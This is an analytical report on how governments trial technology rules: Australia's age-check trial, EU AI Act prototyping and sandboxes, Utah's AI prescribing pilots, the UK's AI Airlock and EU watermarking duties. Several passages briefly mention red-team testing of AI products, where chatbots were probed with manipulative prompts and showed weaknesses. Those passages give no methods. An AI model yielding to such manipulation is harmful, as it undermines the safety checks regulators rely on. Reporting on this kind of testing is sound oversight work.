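The organisers also grouped testers by skin tone. The average error was 2.55 years for the lightest two of six skin types, 2.60 for the middle two and 3.01 for the darkest two. The organisers judged these differences acceptable under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline on discrimination, which they took to allow an error up to 25% above the average. The darkest group's error was 11% above the average of the three groups and 18% above the lightest group's.

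An average error across all ages doesn't show how many children in each group would wrongly pass or fail at 16. The organisers suggested measuring this in further work. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis* describes a Guardian analysis that found the software was less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background. The organisers had reported no substantial difference for Indigenous users, but also admitted that their samples of such groups were too small.

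The evidence on differences in accuracy by sex is even weaker. The organisers noted that some systems were less accurate for female-presenting users near the age limits, but they did not report separate error figures for girls and boys in their fairness analysis.

### The dispute over whether age checks "can be done"

The organisers' main conclusion was that age checks can be done in Australia "privately, efficiently and effectively", and that no substantial technological limitation prevented this. In June 2025, before the final report came out, Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, reported that the software could guess a student's age to within 18 months in only 85% of cases and had repeatedly taken 15-year-olds for people in their 20s and 30s. KJR's Andrew Hammond called this "definitely a problem" in the ABC story, carried by RNZ as *Six months out from social media ban* (2025).

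In The Guardian's *Trial reveals flaws in tech intended to enforce Australian social media ban*, project director Tony Allen replied that most of the programs were accurate to "plus or minus 18 months", which was not foolproof but would help to lower the risk. Both sides used a generous figure. If 85% of guesses were within 18 months, the average error would normally be under a year, about a third of the average error the final report gives for teenagers. The 18-month figure may have covered only some of the systems.

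John Pane, who chairs the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, resigned from the trial's advisory board in mid-August 2025 over the preliminary findings and the accompanying press release. The group's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released* criticises gaps and says some of the evidence contradicted claims that favoured the technology. Senator David Shoebridge argued that the findings "accidentally prove" the ban unworkable, according to Biometric Update's *Takeaways from the final report on Australia’s Age Assurance Technology Trial*. The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group, criticised the trial's analysis of privacy risks and its research ethics.

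The organisers cited an outside check by Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales. But in his published statement, Walsh praised the evaluation plan and predicted good results, so the statement is not an endorsement of the conclusions. The Age Check Certification Scheme also had an interest in the outcome, because a body that certifies age checks gains business when laws require them. In its favour, the scheme had an ethics committee and published its unflattering figures.

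The organisers' main defence of the trial was that it tested whether the technology exists and did not consider whether a government should require it. They called it "a fundamental misunderstanding" to expect face estimation to enforce an exact age limit without a margin of error or a buffer. This is a reasonable description of the technology, but Australia's law sets an exact limit. The organisers left the acceptable error rate to policymakers, so no result could have shown clearly that the checks had failed.

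### What happened once the law applied

Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and more than 300,000 others by early March, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). The platforms supplied these figures under legally enforceable notices. The figures are for accounts rather than children, and one child may have several accounts, including some unused for years.

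eSafety also surveyed 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 in January and February 2026. The share who said their child had an account fell from 49.7% to 31.3%. But among children who had been on Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok before the ban, about seven in ten still had their account. On YouTube it was about half. When eSafety asked why, two-thirds of parents whose child had kept an account said the platform had not yet asked the child to verify their age.

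The regulator's later evaluation surveyed children as well as parents, first around the start of the ban and again in March and April 2026. Account ownership fell from 52% to 42%, according to Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026), which carried the Reuters report. eSafety found that 81.5% of children were still using social media at the follow-up. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026) reports that most children aged 10 to 15 used it as often as before, and that parents knew less about their habits. Part of the gap between the two surveys may come from children whose parents don't know about their accounts.

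The government defended the law by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). A law that many people break can still change what people consider normal. There are small signs of this, such as a fall from 43.3% to 36.3% in the share of children who felt they were missing out by not having social media. Without a comparison group, though, nobody can be sure how much of any change the law caused.

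### How well the trial predicted practice

The trial predicted the accuracy of face scans fairly well. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports a survey by the research company Pureprofile in which close to half of the under-16s who had a face scan passed as older than 16. That share is between the trial's figures for 13- and 14-year-olds. The comparison is rough because the children reported their own results and platforms didn't choose at random whom to scan.

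The trial did not show how seldom platforms would use the scans. Only 31% of the children in Pureprofile's survey had ever had one, while 78% were still on social media. At most about 15 in every 100 children could have got through by fooling a scan, so at least four-fifths of those still on social media got access some other way. Some of them may have been watching without an account, which the law does not cover.

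Platforms also made the errors worse by how they used the checks. eSafety found that some let children repeat the same check until they passed. In the trial, a 13-year-old had a 38% chance of passing. Three independent attempts would raise that to 76%, though the real figure would be somewhat lower because each attempt scans the same face. Some platforms also sent messages encouraging children who had already given an age under 16 to try an age check, and if that age was true, a face scan could only confirm it or wrongly overrule it.

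The organisers could not have observed any of this because they tested suppliers' products, mostly on students who had no account to lose. Meta and Snap contributed documents and interviews, but the trial did not test how the companies would find children among their existing users. It also did not test the systems under heavy use, according to Pickr's *Australia’s age assurance tech tests are out*. Testing the duty itself would have meant having a platform run its whole process on a sample of accounts whose owners' ages were known, then counting how many children remained.

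The trial may matter again in court. In eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant said that she must prove a platform failed to take reasonable steps, and that finding children with accounts is not enough. Courts will consider technological feasibility in deciding what was reasonable. The regulator can cite the trial's finding that age checks work, while a platform can cite the 73% of 15-year-olds who passed, though that error rate does little to justify never asking a child's age.

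In June 2026 the government introduced a bill that would double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let eSafety demand board minutes and internal emails, according to *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that by October the government was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube.

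## Trying out the EU AI Act's requirements

Australia's government tested age checks only after Parliament had set the legal duty, but companies worked through parts of the EU's draft AI Act in 2022, two years before it became law. Other companies have since tried to comply with the final version.

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before putting one on the market, the developer, which the Act calls the provider, must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation and make sure that people can oversee it. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a check against these requirements. For many high-risk uses, the provider does this check itself and no public authority has to approve the system first, so the provider is the first to interpret any vague wording.

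### Open Loop's trial of the draft

Open Loop is a policy-prototyping programme that Meta supports and helps run. Its first European project began in September 2020, before the Act had a draft. Ten AI companies helped design and test a procedure for assessing AI risks, according to Facebook's *Introducing Open Loop*.

The Commission published its draft of the Act in April 2021. In June and July 2022, Open Loop spent three weeks testing parts of it with 62 people from 53 companies, 42 of which had fewer than 50 employees. Open Loop ran the test in partnership with the Estonian government and Malta's digital regulator. Andrade and Zarra, who both worked at Meta, report the results in *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022).

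Participants read extracts from the draft on a closed online forum and answered questions about them, for example how confident they were that they could describe their system as the draft required. They also discussed invented cases, such as a hospital that buys a machine-learning model. Because participants did not have to write the documentation or hand over any data, their answers show what firms thought they could do, and Andrade and Zarra acknowledge that participants may have misjudged this.

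Most participants found the provisions clear and feasible. The table compares their main complaints with the text that became law.

| Draft provision | What participants reported | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Separate roles for a system's "provider" and "user" (Article 3) | 45% of 48 disagreed that the two are always distinct | "User" became "deployer", and suppliers of components must agree in writing what information they will give the provider |
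| Assess the risks of foreseeable misuse (Article 9) | They found it hard to predict how customers or third parties would use a system | Requirement kept |
| Data "free of errors" and "complete" (Article 10) | Unworkable | Data must meet both standards "to the best extent possible" |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Half of 40 were unsure how much detail to give | Requirement kept, with a simplified form for small firms |
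| Human oversight (Article 14) | Overseers would need average or higher technical skills | Deployers must assign competent, trained people |

The complaint about data is the clearest. Under a literal reading of the draft, one mistyped date in a million job applications would have been a breach. Legislators had already found this fault before the trial confirmed it, and the European Parliament was working on softer wording at the time. The organisers showed that wording to participants, who thought it was better but still vague.

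Open Loop's web page *Artificial Intelligence Act* claims that the 2024 Act incorporated many of the programme's key recommendations. The final text matches several of them, but the page does not trace any change to the trial, and others were asking for similar changes.

Some of the faults remain in the final Act. One is a requirement for photographs or illustrations of the "external features" and "internal layout" of any product containing the AI system. Translated, a translation company whose product is software, called this clause "completely obscure" when it was in the draft. Participants also doubted that regulators could use all this documentation without hiring many more staff.

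Andrade and Zarra's report came out in the same month as ChatGPT. The trial could not cover the Act's duties on general-purpose models, because lawmakers added them later.

Participants were confident that they could show their data to be "relevant" and "representative", but found these qualities very hard to quantify. They pointed out that a regulator could not enforce the requirements objectively without objective metrics, and they asked for methods, templates and standards. Four years later the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems because much of this material was still missing.

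### Does it matter that Meta ran the test?

Meta is subject to the Act it was helping to test. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, accuses large technology companies of using privileged access to policymakers to weaken the rules on high-risk systems and on the models behind products like ChatGPT. Open Loop has since called for "urgent and ambitious reform" to boost European innovation. Most participants joined by personal invitation. Meta offered them talks with its AI researchers and gave advertising credits to some that continued to the next phase.

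Most provisions did well, which would be unexpected if the exercise had been designed to discredit the Act. The organisers named the companies and published many of the questions and answers. Participants' interests also differed, and at least five of them sold AI governance products, which are easier to sell when the rules are strict.

Readers do not need to trust Meta to accept some of the findings, such as that a large dataset will contain errors. But predictions that the data requirements would slow down AI development in Europe rest on the opinions of companies that would have to comply with them.

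Bias is more likely to come from what the organisers left out. They did not ask job applicants or patients what they would lose under weaker requirements, and no official tried to check a company's documentation. A public body could use the same method and fill both gaps. Researchers led by Ooms held a separate policy-prototyping workshop on human oversight, according to *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, so the method can be used without Open Loop.

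### Sandboxes for a law already in force

Article 57 of the Act requires every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, which it can share with other countries. The provider and the authority agree on a plan for developing and testing the system. The authority then advises on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and can stop the testing if it finds a serious risk that the provider cannot reduce. At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which the provider can use in its conformity assessment. Participants that follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith do not face administrative fines, but they remain liable for any harm they cause.

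Article 58 requires the Commission to write common rules for entering, operating and leaving the sandboxes. Access must normally be free for small firms. The sandboxes should also help develop tools for testing accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

An authority running a sandbox cannot change the Act's requirements. As Ahern (2025) explains in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, financial sandboxes helped firms with rules written before their products existed, while the EU attached its sandboxes to a law written specifically for AI. If a system fails a requirement, the provider has to change the system. If several providers fail the same requirement, the authority can report this, but it cannot let the next one try different wording.

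Lawmakers considered a broader role for sandboxes. Andrade and Zarra quote a proposed amendment that would have let sandboxes test "possible adaptations of the regulatory framework". The final Act instead lists "evidence-based regulatory learning" among their aims.

Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, also doubts that many firms will want to join. Participation is voluntary, firms may worry about confidentiality, and leaving with a good report does not create a legal presumption that the system complies. Firms do get that presumption if they follow harmonised standards, the detailed technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A firm with a limited budget might reasonably prefer to wait for one.

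### Spain's sandbox

In November 2023, Spain set up a sandbox by decree to study whether the requirements in the proposed AI Act could work in practice. But companies could not apply until 23 December 2024 (*The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service launches the first call*, 2024), almost five months after the Act came into force.

The ministry received 44 applications and in April 2025 provisionally selected 12 high-risk systems from six sectors: essential services, biometrics, employment, critical infrastructure, machinery and healthcare products. The companies received training and advice on their duties, adapted their systems, and then had their compliance checked. According to *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025), by Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, they went through simulated conformity assessments. These covered paperwork, such as records of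 where data came from, and performance, such as error rates and differences between demographic groups.

Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation reported in *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026) that eleven systems had completed the programme by June 2026. The sandbox's main product is a set of 16 non-binding guides, which the government published in December 2025. Two are introductions, 13 explain technical requirements such as risk management and cybersecurity, and one is a checklist tool. AESIA issued them because there were no harmonised standards yet, and plans to update them as standards develop.

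It is harder to find out what the companies struggled with. AESIA wrote one introductory guide partly to answer the most common questions that came up in the sandbox, and illustrated it with hypothetical high-risk systems. So some participants may have had trouble working out how the Act applied to their product before they got to error rates.

Small companies had expected the workload to be a problem. Santi Molins, co-founder of TalentFY, whose software scores job candidates, told the start-up news site Sifted that his eight-person company had no lawyers. Antonio Tripiana of Deale, a 30-person company that had applied for the sandbox, said that developing AI models and integrating them into a platform was already difficult enough. These comments are predictions, not results from the trial.

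The ministry and AESIA's announcements do not give the number of systems that failed each requirement at the first attempt, the cost of the documentation or the reason one system did not finish. Legislators need these results to judge whether a requirement should change. If nine of the 12 systems had failed the same requirement after months of free expert help, the requirement would probably be at fault. A guide on how to meet it would help the next company, but nobody would learn about the nine failures from it.

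### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

In August 2025, Spain had the only AI sandbox running under the Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), citing Ahern, reports that five other countries were setting one up, four had announced plans and 16 had not communicated any. Ahern counted 19 member states that had run a sandbox for financial technology, so inexperience with sandboxes does not explain why so few had one for AI. An AI sandbox does, however, cover a much wider range of products and risks.

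All member states were supposed to have a sandbox by 2 August 2026. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the deadline is now 2 August 2027, and that the Commission's AI Office may set up its own sandbox at EU level.

The same amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk duties. Stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems that serve as safety components in products covered by certain other EU safety laws have until 2 August 2028, a year longer than before. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the publication date as 24 July 2026 and the entry into force as three days later, which was six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have started.

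The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) gives the official reason for the postponement, which is to ensure that "the necessary standards and support measures are in place". In its November 2025 proposal, the Commission also cited late guidance and delays in appointing national authorities, and warned that keeping the original date could greatly increase firms' costs. Missing standards were therefore a main cause, but not the only one. The official texts do not show how much of the delay lawmakers would have wanted anyway, as part of a wider effort to simplify EU digital rules.

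Article 15 of the Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy". Suppose a company's software for screening job applications agrees with experienced recruiters on 90% of them. The Act does not specify whether agreement with recruiters is the right measure, or whether 90% is enough. Without a standard that does, the company has to decide for itself, and an inspector may later disagree.

Open Loop's participants had raised this problem in 2022, when lawmakers could still have made the start date depend on the standards. A fuller trial, in which a company tried to prove that its data were representative and an official tried to check the proof, would have shown that both needed an agreed method. It would not have made the standards arrive sooner, but the EU could have avoided setting a date it had to change at the last minute. In 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the duties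 to the availability of support, with fixed dates as a backstop, but lawmakers chose fixed dates alone. Companies that prepared for August 2026 had spent money early, and job applicants have to wait another 16 months for the protection.

### Staff and tools for testing

The national authorities have to encourage innovation, explain the Act, supervise companies and penalise them. Ahern warns that the sandboxes could interpret the same requirement differently, and that companies might then choose the country whose interpretation suits them best. She wants the Commission and the board of member states to coordinate more firmly. The Commission's common rules for sandboxes were still a draft when Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026) wrote *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*.

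That paper is about tools for technical tests, which not every sandbox will run. The researchers, most of them at the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology, list 11 requirements for these tools. For example, a tool should put results from different tests into a common format, keep a log that nobody can secretly alter, and run on the provider's own computers, so that a hospital's data can stay under its control. None of the six existing tools or frameworks they examined met all 11.

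The common format matters for learning about the law. If Spain's authority reports the overall error rate of a recruitment tool and Italy's reports the difference in error rates between men and women, each can still advise its own company, but the AI Office cannot tell from the two reports whether the accuracy requirement is hard to meet.

Their own software, the Configurator, starts with a questionnaire about the AI system. A language model turns the answers into a profile, which people can correct. Correction is necessary because the model has sometimes put a system in the wrong sector or described the people it affects in too little detail. A tester then selects tests from a catalogue, which had ten integrated tools at the time of the paper. The software is designed to run the tests, store the results and produce separate reports for engineers, lawyers and regulators.

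The researchers tried out part of this in a sandbox pilot with an Italian start-up whose chatbot helps organisations write data protection impact assessments, which EU privacy law requires for risky uses of personal data. An EU-funded project called EUSAIR acted as the regulator. One test measured how well the chatbot resisted harmful or manipulative prompts, and another compared its performance across models and languages. The chatbot showed weaknesses in the first run of the manipulation test. The pilot contributed to an official exit report.

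The pilot covered only the storage, display and reporting of results. The researchers ran the tests outside the Configurator and imported the results. They did not try out the questionnaire or the complete log. One pilot by the software's own developers is evidence that regulators could use these parts, but it does not show that the whole system works.

Buscemi and colleagues also identify a conflict of interest. A provider that influences the choice of tests can make its system look good by leaving some out. The Configurator records which tests the tester selected, so a regulator can see the gaps, but the researchers leave open who should choose the tests. Selective testing is a bigger problem for judging a rule than for judging one product, because if every provider avoided the tests it expected to fail, the AI Office would receive reports suggesting that everyone could comply.

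The chatbot's weaknesses were product faults that the start-up could fix. To find faults in the law, an authority would also have to record, for example, requirements that no available test can verify, or cases where meeting one requirement made it impossible to meet another. In a policy note on sandboxes, CybeRights (2026) also distinguishes testing whether the legal framework is workable from testing compliance.

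### How a lesson can still change the law

The quickest route is guidance. AESIA can revise its guides whenever it learns something, but companies and courts are free to ignore them.

Harmonised standards have more legal weight, and some can still change before the duties start. If sandbox participants cannot work out how to show that their data are representative, the standards bodies can supply a method without any change to the Act. This only works if authorities send the sandbox results to those bodies in time.

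The Commission can itself amend some of the Act's annexes, including the one that lists the contents of the technical documentation, so it might be able to rewrite the clause about photographs. However, it can amend that list only to keep it in line with technical progress.

The Act also requires national authorities to send the AI Office annual reports on their sandboxes, including lessons learned, partly to inform possible changes to the rules (The Regulatory Review, *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*, 2026). The first report is due a year after a sandbox opens, so a country that opens one on the new deadline will report in August 2028, eight months after stand-alone systems have to comply.

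Only Parliament and the Council can change the wording of a requirement such as "an appropriate level of accuracy", and only after the Commission proposes the change. The 2026 amendments took about eight months from proposal to publication, which is fast for the EU, and lawmakers were working against a deadline.

Spain is trying to bring policymakers closer to the trials. A bill its government approved in May 2026 would let sector regulators run their own AI sandboxes, and would require the authorities that make policy in each sector and those that protect fundamental rights to take part. These officials could act on problems with Spanish rules themselves, but they would still have to persuade the Commission to act on a fault in the AI Act.

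## AI products under supervision in Utah and at the UK medicines regulator

Europe's AI sandboxes test products against an existing law. Officials in Utah and at the UK's medicines regulator had not settled their rules for AI, and hoped to learn what to write by supervising products.

### How Utah's agreements work

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office recommends changes to state law and signs agreements that set a state rule aside for one company and one product. The agency that enforces the rule must also sign. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agreements' main aim is to learn whether a rule needs updating "and what the updated version should say".

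According to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, a company first sends a short proposal, then one of 20 to 50 pages or more, which outside clinical and technical experts review. The company also gives officials a demonstration version of its product to attack. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice. The company reports on safety and performance every month, and can use its annual report to ask for a change in the law. The office reports to the legislature each November, so legislators, who can amend the rule, hear directly what the office has learned.

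The relief covers only state enforcement. Patients can still sue, and federal law still applies. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that federal law, like Utah's, technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. The US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, but Utah cannot guarantee that it won't.

### The mental-health chatbot law

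ElizaChat was the first company to sign a regulatory mitigation agreement with Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, according to The Enterprise's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs first regulatory mitigation agreement*. Schools can offer its app to teenagers to improve their mental wellness. In 2025 the legislature passed H.B. 452, which limits what mental-health chatbots may do with personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI.

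The office lists H.B. 452 among the laws it supported but does not say that any provision came from the ElizaChat agreement. Officials could have seen the need for both duties without a trial, because a chatbot that poses as a person is objectionable however well it works. The law tightened the rules in the field where the office had first offered relief, which is slight evidence against regulatory capture. The office adds that clear standards gave companies a defined way to offer these products.

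### Letting AI renew prescriptions

Doctronic's pilot, which began in January 2026, has the most published evidence. Its AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written, and covers about 190 medicines, none of them controlled substances. Patients answer questions about side effects, allergies and other drugs, and the AI then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. In phase one, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In phase two, physicians review renewals soon after they are issued, and in phase three they review random samples.

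Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a reviewing physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Physicians thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them.

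Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the AI's recommendations. The 97% figure is also biased upward, because the second physician saw only the disagreements and so could raise the rate but not lower it. If a second physician had also checked the approved renewals and questioned one in 20, both physicians would have supported only about 86% of the AI's recommendations.

A better benchmark is how often two physicians disagree about the same case, and the office asks companies for this figure. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The state has also started an independent evaluation.

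Even perfect agreement would not show that patients were safe, because two physicians reading the same short questionnaire could both miss a kidney problem that appears only in the patient's hospital record. About three months into the pilot, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, that outside testers had found weaknesses under deliberate misuse, and that there was no robust evidence of benefits yet.

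### What Utah changed during the pilot

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that the board had learned of the pilot only after it went live, and asked the state to suspend it. The state refused the next day because physicians were still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The office and the board later set up a joint working group.

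Critics also wanted Doctronic to obtain a patient's full medical record before renewing a prescription. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) advised against requiring this. The office estimated that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and noted that pharmacists and telehealth services already renew prescriptions without full records. It also conceded that records matter most for chronic illness, which Doctronic's patients have.

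Instead, the office proposed that Doctronic ask each patient for access to their records or offer a free telehealth appointment, and write down the reason if the patient declines. This is the closest Utah has come to testing whether a requirement is feasible. If most patients decline for privacy reasons, a compulsory version would force them to choose between privacy and the service. If they decline because they have no previous doctor, many of them could not comply.

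The pilot exposed other faults. Doctronic's terms of service said that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the waiver and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. It now bars all participants from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. It also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

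Doctronic could originally move to phase two after 250 prescriptions in total, so 240 renewals of blood-pressure pills and ten of antidepressants might have ended advance review for both. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions.

### The acne pilot as a test design

In October 2026 Utah added three pilots, for acne treatment, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The acne pilot, by Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's because the AI diagnoses the patient and issues a new prescription. The AI can prescribe only from a short list of topical treatments, and it must turn away or refer minors, pregnant patients and severe cases.

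*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes how oversight loosens as the number of patients grows. The last column shows how much each stage could reveal about the error rate. If reviewers find no serious errors in *n* independent cases, the true rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

| Stage | Physician's role | Highest likely error rate if reviewers find none |
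|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription in advance | 3% |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews decisions afterwards | 0.6% |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the sample size |

The order is sensible because physicians can stop a bad prescription while the error rate is least certain, and they spend less time on checks as evidence builds up. But 500 patients are too few to reveal rare harms reliably. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in 2,000, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no case among the first 500.

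The office's general rules for such pilots also require two physicians to independently approve each early prescription. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a case it should have blocked. Under these rules, the final samples are monthly rather than weekly and cover at least 10% of cases. A severe adverse event returns the system to full review. Fixing the thresholds in advance also gives some protection against regulatory capture.

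The acne pilot has no comparison group of similar patients who see a doctor, so it can't show whether the AI does better or worse than ordinary care. The office acknowledged that Doctronic's results may also reflect a selection effect among its users.

The pilots also test products more than rules. The state's slides list four possible long-term models:

- AI that works under a physician's supervision
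- a licence for AI, with a supervised "digital residency"
- evidence from structured clinical trials
- oversight throughout the system's life, including checks for bias and declining performance

The prescribing pilots all use much the same staged review, so their results will not show which of these models works best. Utah is improving its checks on companies' figures. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state has brought in outside evaluators.

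### The UK's AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened the AI Airlock, its sandbox for AI medical devices, in April 2024. Under UK device law, the "intended purpose" that a maker declares for its product determines whether software counts as a medical device and how much evidence it needs. Much of the guidance assumes that the product will keep doing the same thing.

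Phase one ended in March 2025 and produced four case studies, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). One lesson, Hospital Management reports, was that makers need to keep monitoring a product after launch for changes in performance and for users who rely on it too much.

Phase two ran from April 2025 to May 2026. The MHRA chose seven products from 51 applications and set questions about existing rules for each one. The table summarises the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

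| Product | Main question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| TORTUS, which writes notes from consultations | When does note-taking become clinical advice? | 39% of real notes showed signs of going beyond the intended purpose, or 20% with safeguards |
| Numan's Nu and Aegis, for weight management | When does wellness support become a medical device? | Features that are low-risk separately can together amount to a medical device |
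| NHS England's Safe Summarisation, for discharge summaries | How should the maker monitor and update it? | Using one AI model to grade another's output is not enough on its own |
| Eye2Gene, for genetic eye disease | How can a maker monitor performance with few patients? | A statistically detectable change may not matter clinically |
| DeepX AI, for skin lesions | How can a maker detect bias across skin tones? | Good overall results can hide poor results for one group |
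| PANProfiler Colorectal, for tissue images | Which accuracy measures are suitable? | Agreement with other tests may be the better measure if no test is fully reliable |
| Octopath, for cancer slides | How should regulators evaluate such systems? | It found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, so they may be the wrong benchmark |

Only TORTUS, Safe Summarisation and PANProfiler went through technical tests. The findings on the other four come mainly from workshops with regulators, clinicians, patients and the companies. Even the "real-world" tests used past or synthetic data, and their results did not affect patients' care. The Airlock is therefore safer than Utah's pilots, but regulators learn less from it about how doctors and patients behave.

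TORTUS had two safeguards. One removed invented content and worked in both laboratory and real-world tests. The other blocked attempts to manipulate the system. It greatly reduced out-of-scope output in the laboratory but made no significant difference with real users, who were not trying to manipulate the system, so the fall from 39% to 20% probably came mostly from the first safeguard. Under a rule that accepted laboratory results alone, the second safeguard would have seemed more effective than it was in real use.

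The Airlock also raised doubts about human oversight, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Workshop participants expected doctors to check a reliable tool less carefully over time. A hospital could then comply with a rule that a doctor review every note even if its doctors had largely stopped reading them. The MHRA suggests tracking how long reviewers spend and how much they edit. An inspector could check these measures more easily than whether oversight is "meaningful".

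### Has the Airlock changed any guidance?

The phase two report, which is not itself formal guidance, contains 31 recommendations, including new guidance on when software counts as a medical device and on accuracy measures for AI diagnostics. The MHRA has also shared its findings with a national commission advising it on a new framework for AI in healthcare.

The closest thing to a change in law concerns software updates. PANProfiler's maker compared two versions of its product. The newer one was more accurate and had the same purpose and risk, but current guidance is unclear on whether such an update needs a new assessment. One solution is a predetermined change control plan, which lists in advance the updates a maker may release without another assessment. Draft UK regulations that would allow these plans came out while the MHRA was writing its report.

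The plans would cover only products overseen by independent assessors known as approved bodies. PANProfiler is outside that group, so the draft would not solve the problem its maker had demonstrated. The MHRA does not say that the Airlock led to the draft, although Airlock participants had called the lack of such provisions a significant barrier.

An independent evaluation by the research agency Woodnewton found that participants liked the programme, but their most consistent complaint was the lack of clearer guidance and policy change. Technical experts thought testing needed six to 12 months, longer than phase two allowed. The Airlock now has funding for three more years and has made it a priority to turn its findings into guidance.

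### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act in the US Congress in September 2025. It would let AI companies apply to have federal regulations waived or modified for two years, with renewals for up to ten years in total. The White House's science and technology office would run the programme. Cruz argues that outdated federal rules hold back American companies in their competition with China. He also says that applicants would still have to explain the risks and how they would reduce them.

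The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the SANDBOX Act "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation" in its report *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (September 2026). The bill appears not to have passed either chamber of Congress.

Utah also waives rules, but each agreement sets the supervision and the conditions for loosening it, and the agency responsible for the rule must consent. The federal bill would require reports to Congress on the waivers, which would show which rules companies want to avoid. Lawmakers would also need data on what happened to the people those rules protect, and someone would have to collect it.

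Brian Anderson, who heads the industry group Coalition for Health AI, thinks the biggest obstacle for AI in healthcare is a lack of proof that the tools work, not policy (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). If he is right, waivers alone would do little to help the companies that make these tools.

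## Watermarking and labelling mandates against what AI systems do

Utah and the MHRA supervised AI products while still deciding what to require of them. The EU instead set its requirement to mark AI-generated content first, in 2024, and gave companies two years to work out how to meet it. Some companies have since published how their marks work and how often their detectors find them, so the wording of the requirement can be compared with measurements.

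### The duties in late 2026

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of any system that generates audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Systems that only help with standard editing are exempt. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

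The marking duty applies to systems, such as apps and websites, and not to the models inside them. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) explain in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* that model developers as such are not covered, so a company that builds an image app on someone else's model must ensure the images are marked. Open-source systems are not exempt. Businesses that publish AI content have separate duties, such as telling viewers that a video is a deepfake.

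New systems have had to comply since 2 August 2026. The amending law that postponed the Act's high-risk duties also gave systems already on the market until 2 December, according to *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026).

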